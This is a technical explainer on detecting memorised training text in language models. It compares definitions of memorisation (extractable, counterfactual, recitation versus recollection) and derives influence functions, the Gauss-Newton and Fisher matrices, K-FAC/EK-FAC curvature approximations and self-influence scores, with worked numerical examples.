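# Detecting memorised training text in generative Transformers with influence functions and loss curvature

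## What counts as memorised text in a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Large ones learn from vast collections of web pages, books and code, and they sometimes reproduce passages of that training text word for word. This copying can expose private details or copyrighted work, and makes it harder to judge how much a model has learnt beyond recall. Researchers usually detect it by prompting the model with the opening of a training passage and comparing the output with the original. They have also looked for traces of memorisation in gradients, the quantities used to adjust the model during training. Influence functions estimate how much a given training passage changed the model. Curvature methods look for memorised text in directions of weight change that barely affect the model's average error. Whether either approach works depends on the definition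 of "memorised", and two widely used definitions disagree about some ordinary passages.

### Prediction, loss and slope

Nearly all large language models learn by next-token prediction, as *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) notes. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a passage is any stretch of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss. For a passage x of N tokens it takes this form in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024):

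$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 on the passage. If it gave each one a probability of 0.5, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69.

Whoever runs a language model must choose a decoding rule to turn its probabilities into text. The simplest is greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the most probable next token. Because this involves no randomness, the same prompt should always give the same output, which suits a test of verbatim copying. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), exact comparison under greedy decoding is the most common way to quantify memorisation, both in research and in developers' reports on new models.

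A model's weights can be pictured as a position on a map, and the loss as the height of the ground there. The gradient is the slope at that position, a vector with one entry per weight that gives how the loss on a passage changes as that weight changes. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move in a given direction. On the floor of a long, narrow valley, curvature is high across the valley, where the ground soon steepens, and low along it, where the slope barely changes. A real model has as many independent directions as it has weights, and each passage has its own landscape over the same map. Training descends the average of these landscapes, so a direction can be nearly level on average but steep for one passage.

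### Three passages

Three examples show how far the definitions diverge.

The Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln's 1863 speech, appears in many web documents. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used its opening lines as a test case on a model with 52 billion parameters.

Another example is an invented forum post in which someone explains how they freed a seized bicycle seatpost with a hair dryer. It appears once in the training data, and nothing else there closely resembles it.

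The last example is a counting sequence that runs "Line 101, Line 102, Line 103" and so on for a page. Any competent model can continue it, whether or not that exact run of numbers was in its training data.

### Extractable text

Most later work builds on the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A 
passage from the training data is split into a prefix of k tokens and a continuation. The passage is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given the prefix and decoding greedily, outputs exactly that continuation. In the paper's example, a model trained on "My phone number is 555-6789" produces the number when prompted with "My phone number is". *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls this "discoverable" memorisation and keeps "extractable" for text that at least one prompt of any kind can draw out.

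Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, whose training text and training order are public. For these models Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, set k to 32. They took the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, prompted the model with 32 of them and compared the next 32. If S is the true sequence and G the generated one, the memorisation score is the share of positions at which they agree:

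$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbf{1}[S_{32+i}=G_{32+i}]$$

Only a score of 1 counts as extractable. Lower scores need careful interpretation because the comparison goes position by position. In one of Biderman and colleagues' made-up examples, the output has nearly the right words, but two are swapped and one is added early on. The added word shifts everything after it out of position, so the score is 0.3.

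By this definition, the Gettysburg Address is memorised in any model that can recite it. The forum post may or may not be memorised, and only the test can show which. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely regurgitate strings that appear only a few times in the training data. The counting sequence also counts as memorised if the same run of numbers appears anywhere in the training data. This is awkward, because the model would have continued the sequence correctly even without having seen it in training.

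Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a model trained on the test passages and to a similarly sized GPT-2 model trained on a different dataset. The first model completed 40% of the passages, and GPT-2 completed about 6%. The sample deliberately over-represents duplicated text, so neither figure is a rate for the training data as a whole. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

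Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a model completed verbatim, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the passages. When they searched the training data for a random handful of these, they found near-duplicates (almost identical text) of every one, so the 40% does not reflect predictability alone. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the model still completed only about 1%, and a larger share of these were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

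One remedy is to measure predictability directly. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training cutoff. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so the false-positive floor was about a quarter of the training rate. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Longer continuations therefore remove most of the problem for encyclopedia prose, but they do little for a counting sequence, which is as easy to continue at token 50 as at token ten. A counting sequence should instead be compared with other counting sequences that the model never trained on. The model would presumably complete those equally well, in which case there are no grounds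 for calling the original memorised.

The greedy test also misses some memorised text. In Carlini and colleagues' sample, the share of passages extractable from a 6-billion-parameter model rose from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450, so a negative result applies only to the prefix tested. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-ran the 32-token test on passages from Biderman and colleagues' published list and could not confirm 10 to 20% of them. They suspect the cause is small differences in hardware and software, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

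Cooper and colleagues replace the yes-or-no outcome with the probability that the model generates the continuation when it samples its tokens at random. They also distinguish memorised text from extractable text, which the greedy test does not. A passage is memorised if its probability is higher than that of any comparable unseen text, and extractable only if it is memorised and a realistic number of attempts would produce it. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorised, and the model would generate 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 queries.

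### Counterfactual memorisation

A different approach starts from what training on the passage changed. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training passage x as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. The left-hand term averages over subsets that include x, and the right-hand term averages over subsets that leave it out. M is per-token accuracy, the fraction of tokens in x for which the model's top guess is right when it is given the true preceding tokens. If models trained on the forum post get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 40%, the post's counterfactual memorisation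 is 0.5.

Nobody can compute this measure exactly, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and then compared the models trained on a given document with the models that weren't. Each model was a small Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with about 112 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues rejected the measure for large models because it requires training hundreds or thousands of them. Influence functions are appealing largely because they could estimate a similar quantity from a single trained model.

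The examples are now judged differently. The counting sequence scores close to zero because models predict it well with or without training on it. The Gettysburg Address also scores close to zero, but because other copies remain when one is removed. If twenty other documents contain the speech and each subset keeps a quarter of all documents, only about 0.3% of subsets (0.75 to the power of 20) lack all twenty copies. Nearly every model trained without one particular copy would therefore still have learnt the speech from another. Zhang and colleagues found low scores for templated documents with many near-duplicates. The difference would be large if every copy were removed at once, so the result depends on treating the single document as the unit.

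Of the three, only the forum post can score high on counterfactual memorisation, and even then it may not be extractable. A model that predicts 90% of the post's tokens correctly still gets about three in every 32 wrong, and a single error fails the verbatim test. A detector that tracked counterfactual memorisation perfectly would therefore miss the speech, which the model can recite, and might flag the post even if the model can't reproduce it.

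### Recitation, recollection and reconstruction

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, keep the extractability test and sort the passages that pass it by why they might have passed. Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses. Reconstruction covers predictable patterns, which the model can complete without having stored them. Recollection covers the remaining passages, which the model reproduces after only a few occurrences. The Gettysburg Address is an example of recitation, the counting sequence is an example of reconstruction, and the forum post, if it is extractable, is an example of recollection.

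The cut-off of six duplicates is based on differences in loss. Memorised passages generally have lower loss than others, and in the largest Pythia model the difference was widest for passages with six duplicates and almost vanished for very common ones. The boundaries between categories are still rough. The rule for reconstruction covers only short repeating sequences and incrementing numbers, so other formulaic text falls into other categories. Duplicate counts include only exact 32-token matches, so a passage with a count of one may have many near-duplicates, unlike the forum post. Much of the natural-language text classed as recollection was legal or liturgical, and may be slight variants of common passages.

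Recitation accounts for most of the text that Pythia models of every size reproduce verbatim, but recollection grows fastest with scale, rising from 4.49% of memorised passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Recollection matters more for privacy, because a forum post is more likely to contain private information than a software licence.

### Scoring, tracing and locating

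Gradient-based methods serve three different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

In scoring, the researcher already has a training passage and wants to measure how strongly the model memorised it. One candidate measure is self-influence, the estimated effect of a training passage on the model's prediction of that same passage. Scoring fits the case of the forum post, where the researcher has the post and the model and must decide whether to flag the post.

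Tracing works backwards from the model's output to the training data. Grosse and colleagues started with a piece of text, such as the lines from Lincoln's speech, and searched for the training sequences with the most influence on it. They contrast this with the work of Zhang and colleagues, who started with chosen training examples and measured the effect of training on them. A good trace of the speech should lead to documents that contain it, but the counting sequence may have no particular source.

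Locating memorisation means finding the weights involved in it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature to look for parts of a model's weight matrices that serve recitation across many memorised passages, and removed those parts to suppress it. They tested recitation on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token continuation, a different threshold from the one used for Pythia. Finding these weights does not identify individual memorised passages, which would also require measuring how strongly each passage engages them.

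All three tasks differ from membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced as the problem of deciding whether a record was in a model's training set, using access to the model. Someone who scores a known training passage already knows it was in the training set and wants to know what the model retained. Extracting a training passage establishes membership, because the definition requires the passage to be in the data. But a passage can be detectable by membership inference and still be practically impossible to extract. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) gives the example of a text that was vulnerable to membership inference but would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence, which is a chance of roughly one in 100,000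 per attempt.

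## How do influence functions combine gradients and curvature?

An influence function is calculated on one trained model, which avoids the hundreds of training runs needed to measure counterfactual memorisation. It estimates how the weights would change if a single passage counted slightly more in training, and how that change would affect a prediction. The passage's gradient gives the direction of the push on the weights, and the curvature of the average loss determines how far they move in response. Statisticians devised the technique in the 1970s, and researchers first applied it to deep learning in 2017.

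### Reweighting one passage

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on passage $z$, now summed over its tokens instead of averaged. Training on $N$ passages looks for the weights that minimise

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Suppose it finds them, at $\theta^*$. Now give one passage $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The optimum moves to

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\big[J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\big]$$

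Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ is the same as adding a second copy of the passage, and setting it to $-1/N$ deletes the passage. Retraining would locate the new optimum, but at great expense. Calculus offers a shortcut, because the gradient is zero at any such minimum. For every small $\epsilon$, therefore,

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term changes only because the weights move, which contributes the Hessian $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives of $J$) times the rate of movement. The second term changes because its coefficient grows, which contributes $\nabla L$. It also changes because the weights move, but that part still has $\epsilon$ in front of it and vanishes at $\epsilon=0$. What remains is $H\,d\theta^*/d\epsilon+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0$, or

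$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation, which uses the implicit function theorem. The theorem guarantees that the optimum moves smoothly with $\epsilon$ if $H$ is invertible.

With a single weight, $H$ is a number $h$, and the optimum moves a distance $\epsilon g/h$ against the slope $g$ of the passage's loss. The weight therefore moves further when the curvature is lower. If $g=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, it moves by 0.001 when $h=1$ and by 1 when $h=0.001$. With many weights, $H$ has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature in that direction. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ divides its component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue.

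The last step turns a movement of the weights into a change in behaviour. Let $f(\theta)$ be any quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a completion given its prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Multiplying the influence by $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding one extra copy of the passage to the training data. If $f$ is a log-probability, a positive influence means training on the passage makes the completion more likely.

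The formula has three factors, and the order of multiplication affects how much compute it takes. To trace an output back to its sources, Grosse and colleagues multiply the query's gradient by the inverse curvature matrix once, then take the dot product of the result with each candidate passage's gradient. They still need to compute one gradient per candidate, which over a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did. Scoring passages by self-influence also requires a separate multiplication by the inverse for each passage, because every passage is its own query.

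### When training has not settled at one optimum

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that this minimum is unique. For neural networks, neither assumption usually holds. A network with more weights than it needs can have many equally good settings, so the loss is flat in some directions. The curvature in those directions is zero, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Developers also tend to stop training before it converges, to save money or avoid overfitting. The gradient of the average loss is then not zero, and some curvatures may be negative, which makes the formula move the weights the wrong way in those directions.

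In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated how much this reduces the accuracy of influence estimates by comparing them with the results of deleting a training example and retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single optimum, but poorly for neural networks. They split the disagreement into five parts. Two of these, the errors from extrapolating in a straight line and from approximating the inverse, were comparatively small.

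The other three came from a mismatch between the questions. Retraining from scratch can reach a different optimum than further training from the finished weights would. Damping, which adds a small constant to every eigenvalue so that none is zero, keeps the weights near their starting point. Further training also improves an unconverged network in ways unrelated to the deleted example.

Bae and colleagues therefore wrote down the question that influence functions do answer, and named the answer the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at which training stopped, converged or not. The response to giving passage $z$ extra weight is

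$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right]$$

The middle term is the extra weight on the passage. The last penalises any movement of the weights, and its coefficient $\lambda$ is the damping constant. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence, the amount by which a loss exceeds its straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs. If $u$ is the vector of outputs on passage $i$, $u^s$ is its value at $\theta^s$, and $\ell_i$ is the loss as a function of those outputs, then

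$$D_i=\ell_i(u)-\ell_i(u^s)-\nabla \ell_i(u^s)^{\top}(u-u^s)$$

For cross-entropy, the true next token cancels out of this expression, leaving the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The expression therefore penalises any change in the model's predictions on the other training passages, even a change that improves them.

Both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$ and can't be negative anywhere. The finished weights are therefore optimal at $\epsilon=0$ by construction, however early training stopped. Differentiating as before gives

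$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$, the Gauss-Newton matrix, replaces the Hessian. It is the Hessian that the loss would have if the network's outputs depended on its weights in a straight line:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i$$

$J_i$ is the derivative of the outputs on passage $i$ with respect to the model's parameters, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For cross-entropy, no eigenvalue of $G$ is negative, so adding a positive $\lambda$ makes every eigenvalue at least $\lambda$ and ensures that the inverse exists. Practitioners were already using this damped formula as a workaround. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that it gives the exact influence for the Bregman problem when the change in a training passage's weight is infinitesimal.

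Bae and colleagues tested the reinterpretation on image classifiers trained on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They deleted random training examples one at a time and measured the change in loss on test images. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the change that influence functions predicted and the change under each alternative.

| Image classifier | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
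|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column makes the method look slightly better than it is. A detector that flags the highest-scoring passages depends on their order, and the rank correlations with the Bregman response were lower for three of the five networks (0.52 for LeNet, 0.76 for ResNet-20 and 0.77 for VGG13). The only text model Bae and colleagues tested was a two-layer Transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus. It showed the same pattern, and the largest part of the disagreement came from stopping training before convergence.

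Grosse and colleagues extended the comparison to a language model with 810 million parameters, where they could only approximate the Bregman response by running many optimisation steps. Their influence estimates correlated with it better than plain dot products between gradients did, so including the curvature matrix improves the estimates. They did not test whether the Bregman response captures what happens in training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network.

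This limits what an influence score can show about memorisation. Counterfactual memorisation depends on retraining from scratch, as in the table's first column of correlations, whereas an influence function estimates a local response in one model. The two may still rank passages similarly, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

Repeated text such as the Gettysburg Address is also difficult to handle, because adding up the influences of its individual copies assumes that the response stays linear. In Bae and colleagues' digit classifiers, the error of the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, therefore evaluates its estimates against the full, nonlinear Bregman response.

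### The Fisher matrix

The Gauss-Newton matrix has a twin that is easier to estimate. The outputs in question are the model's logits, the raw scores, one per vocabulary token, that a function named softmax converts into probabilities. The Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive those probabilities are to the weights:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim p(\cdot\mid x,\theta)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat{y}\mid x,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat{y}\mid x,\theta)^{\top}\Big]$$

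In practice, one feeds the model a real training passage as context and draws a token $\hat{y}$ at each position from the model's probabilities. Backpropagation then computes the gradient for the drawn tokens. Grosse and colleagues call this a pseudo-gradient because training never uses it. Multiplying it by its transpose and averaging over many passages gives $F$.

Drawing the tokens from the model matters because using the true next tokens instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues warn has less favourable properties. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The derivative of the drawn token's log-probability with respect to the second logit is 0.7 if the second token is drawn, which happens 30% of the time, and −0.3 otherwise. The average square is $0.3\times0.49+0.7\times0.09=0.21$.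 If the second token were the true one and we used it instead of a random draw, the square would always be 0.49.

The curvature of the loss with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)=0.3\times0.7$, which is also 0.21. More generally, for softmax outputs with cross-entropy loss, both calculations give the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, so the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that the two are equal because the curvature of the loss does not depend on which token is correct, so averaging over sampled tokens does not change it. The equality holds for a language model when the softmax is treated as part of the loss and the loss is a sum over tokens, which is why $L$ is a sum here.

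For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. Moving the weights along an eigenvector of $F$ with a small eigenvalue therefore barely changes the model's predictions on the dataset as a whole, though it could still change them a lot on a few passages.

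### K-FAC: two small matrices per layer

The full matrix for a large model is too big to store. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the problem manageable. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training.

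A layer with a $P \times M$ weight matrix $W$ maps an input vector $a$ of $M$ activations (the network's intermediate values) to an output vector $s=Wa$ with $P$ entries. If $\delta$ is the pseudo-gradient with respect to $s$, then the pseudo-gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product $\delta a^{\top}$, whose entry for the weight linking input $k$ to output $j$ is $\delta_j a_k$.

K-FAC makes two simplifications. It ignores all interaction between layers, so each layer has its own block of the Fisher matrix. Within a layer, it treats activations and output gradients as statistically independent. An entry of the exact block is an average of the form $\mathbb{E}[a_k a_m\,\delta_j\delta_l]$, and K-FAC replaces it with $\mathbb{E}[a_k a_m]\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_l]$. Two modest matrices now describe the whole block:

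$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}],\qquad F_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S$$

$A$ is the covariance of the activations and $S$ is the covariance of the output gradients, both computed without subtracting the mean. $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, a matrix containing every product of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $S$.

Martens and Grosse acknowledged that the second simplification is "a major approximation" and unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions. They defended it on practical grounds. In a small digit classifier where they could compute the exact Fisher matrix, K-FAC reproduced the matrix's coarse structure.

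This factorisation greatly reduces storage and computation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, or about 67 million weights, the exact block has $(MP)^2$ entries, about 4.5 million billion. The two factors together have $M^2+P^2$, about 285 million. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so inverting the block only requires inverting $A$ and $S$. This reduces the number of operations from the order of $(MP)^3$ to $M^3+P^3$, here from about $3\times10^{23}$ to about $4.5\times10^{12}$. To apply the inverse to a gradient, one arranges the gradient as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as $W$ and computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

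Estimating $A$ and $S$ requires only a sample of text. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The sample need not come from the training set. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) studies code models of 3 to 7 billion parameters whose developers had not disclosed the training data, and estimates curvature from a public collection of code instead. To save resources, it also keeps only the smaller of the two factors for each weight matrix. The paper aims to distinguish malicious batches of prompts from harmless ones, a task that may require a less accurate approximation than tracing a passage to its source.

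All three language-model studies (Grosse et al., Merullo et al. and Quinzan et al.) applied K-FAC or its refinement only to the multilayer-perceptron layers, which process each token position separately and hold most of a Transformer's weights. Their calculations therefore leave out any trace of a passage in the attention layers, which move information between positions.

### Eigenvectors and the EK-FAC correction

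K-FAC also makes the eigenvectors easy to find. Applied to a weight change $V$, the approximate Fisher block gives $SVA$. Let $u$ be an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\sigma$, and $v$ an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\alpha$. Now choose the outer product $V=uv^{\top}$:

$$S\,(uv^{\top})A=(Su)(Av)^{\top}=\sigma\alpha\,uv^{\top}$$

Multiplying by the block only scales the matrix $uv^{\top}$ by $\sigma\alpha$, so $uv^{\top}$ is an eigenvector of the block and $\sigma\alpha$ is its curvature. The layer in the example has 67 million such directions, one for each pair of a $u$ and a $v$, but 20,480 vectors describe them all.

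Adding a small multiple of the direction $uv^{\top}$ to the weights makes the layer add a vector along $u$ to its output, in proportion to the input's component along $v$. Curvature in this direction is low if inputs seldom point along $v$ or if the model's predictions hardly change when the output moves along $u$. Merullo and colleagues edit a model's weights using these same outer products.

The product $\sigma\alpha$ is only as good as the independence assumption behind it. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced a correction, eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC or EK-FAC, that keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and measures the curvature along each one directly. If $\mathcal{D}W$ is the pseudo-gradient arranged as a matrix, the new eigenvalue for the pair $(u_i,v_j)$ is its average squared component in that direction:

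$$\Lambda_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i^{\top}\,\mathcal{D}W\,v_j)^2\big]$$

For Transformers, the correction fixes a flaw that arises because a layer uses the same weights at every token position. A passage's gradient is therefore a sum of outer products, one per token. The curvature would be $T$ times that of a single token if the $T$ terms were unrelated and averaged zero, and $T^2$ times if they were identical. Real text lies somewhere between, and the factor probably varies by direction. Directions related to a passage's topic should give similar terms throughout, while those related to grammar may not.

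Grosse and colleagues fit $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then compute $\Lambda$ from pseudo-gradients summed over the whole passage. The eigenvalues therefore include the correlations between tokens, but the eigenvectors may still be slightly wrong.

Damping also becomes simple, because adding $\lambda I$ to the matrix just adds $\lambda$ to every $\Lambda_{ij}$. K-FAC only approximates this, since it inverts its two factors separately. Multiplying a gradient by the damped inverse means expressing it in the eigenvector basis, dividing each component by $\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda$, and converting back.

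EK-FAC needs extra storage because it keeps both sets of eigenvectors and one eigenvalue per weight. For the example layer, this comes to 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights. Grosse and colleagues split each layer of their largest models into smaller blocks to save memory. Finding the eigenvectors takes the most computation, but it happens once per model. After that, each multiplication by the inverse takes on the order of $M^2P+MP^2$ operations per layer.

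The main alternative, an iterative method named LiSSA, may need thousands of steps for every query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. When Grosse and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the Bregman response, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and, over several queries, far faster. However, as the 2018 paper cautioned, a better approximation of the curvature matrix does not guarantee a better approximation of its inverse times a gradient, which is what influence functions need. Barez and colleagues describe a newer method, ASTRA, that uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver and so computes this product more accurately.

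### Self-influence, direction by direction

Self-influence uses the passage itself as the query. Let $f$ be the passage's own log-probability. Its gradient is then $-\nabla L$, and the two minus signs cancel. Write $c_i$ for the component of the passage's gradient along the $i$-th eigenvector and $\mu_i$ for the corresponding eigenvalue. Then

$$\text{self-influence}(z)=\nabla L^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L=\sum_i\frac{c_i^2}{\mu_i+\lambda}$$

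Each direction in parameter space adds a separate term to a passage's influence on itself, and lower curvature makes that term larger. No term can be negative, so giving a passage more weight in training never makes that passage less likely, at least for small changes in weight.

Suppose a passage's gradient has a component of 0.1 in each of two directions, one with an eigenvalue of 1 and the other with an eigenvalue of 0.001. With damping of 0.01, the high-curvature direction contributes $0.01/1.01\approx0.0099$ and the low-curvature direction contributes $0.01/0.011\approx0.91$, about 92 times as much. With damping of 1, the contributions are 0.005 and 0.00999, and the ratio falls to about two.

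Damping therefore determines how far self-influence reflects low-curvature directions. Differences between eigenvalues well below $\lambda$ hardly affect the score. With damping of 0.01, for example, eigenvalues of 0.001 and 0.00001 give divisors that differ by only about 10%. If $\lambda$ far exceeds every eigenvalue, the score reduces to the squared length of the gradient divided by a constant, so curvature no longer affects it. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of its mean eigenvalue. In the two-direction example, that would be about 0.05, giving a ratio of about 21. Two studies that compute self-influence with different damping may thus measure noticeably different things.

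Under EK-FAC, an eigenvalue is the average squared component of the pseudo-gradients in the corresponding direction. If the model's probabilities are roughly right, true gradients should have squared components of similar size. A typical passage would then have a squared component of about 1 in the steep direction and 0.001 in the flat one. The example passage has 0.01 in both, which is a hundredth of the usual amount in the steep direction and ten times the usual amount in the flat one. It scores highly because its gradient is unusually large in the flat direction, where most passages have very small gradients.

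This is the formal link between influence and low-curvature directions. It says nothing yet about whether memorised passages have gradients of this kind.

### When a passage fits too well

Some of them might not, as the case of a single token shows. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $p-1$, and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. Both shrink towards zero as training pushes $p$ towards 1. The last column of the table divides the squared gradient by the curvature, which gives the token's self-influence in the artificial case where the token supplies all the curvature and there is no damping.

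| Probability of correct token | Gradient, $p-1$ | Curvature, $p(1-p)$ | Squared gradient ÷ curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.0010 |

Between the first row and the last, the gradient falls by a factor of 500 and the curvature by a factor of about 250. The score divides the squared gradient by the curvature, so it falls about a thousandfold. With damping of 0.01, it falls more than ten-thousandfold, because the divisor cannot shrink below 0.01. The fall is larger still in a real network, where the curvature is averaged over the whole dataset and fitting one passage barely changes it. If the logits stay equally sensitive to the weights, almost all of the 250,000-fold fall in the squared gradient carries through to the score.

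A perfectly fitted passage can therefore have a very small gradient in the finished model. If a model gives each token of the Gettysburg Address a probability of 0.999, the speech will have a tiny gradient and probably a tiny self-influence. The forum post about the bicycle seatpost could be extractable with a probability of only 0.6 on each token, because greedy decoding only needs the correct token to rank first. Its logit gradients would be 400 times as large as those of the speech, and their squares 160,000 times as large. A threshold on self-influence might therefore flag only the post, even though both passages would pass the extraction test.

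At $p=0.01$, the gradient is −0.99 and the curvature is 0.0099, so the squared gradient divided by the curvature is 99. Text that the model has failed to learn can thus score far higher than text it has memorised. A high self-influence in the finished model is therefore ambiguous unless one also knows how well the model predicts the passage.

Earlier versions of the model may preserve gradient information that the final one has lost. TracIn, another method that Barez and colleagues describe, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and omits the curvature matrix. At each of several checkpoints, it takes the dot product of two passages' gradients and multiplies it by the size of the training step at that point. It then adds up the results. For a passage paired with itself, the score is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. A passage that the model fitted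 poorly at first and perfectly later therefore keeps a high score if a checkpoint was saved while its gradient was still large.

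## Can a passage's influence on itself show that it was memorised?

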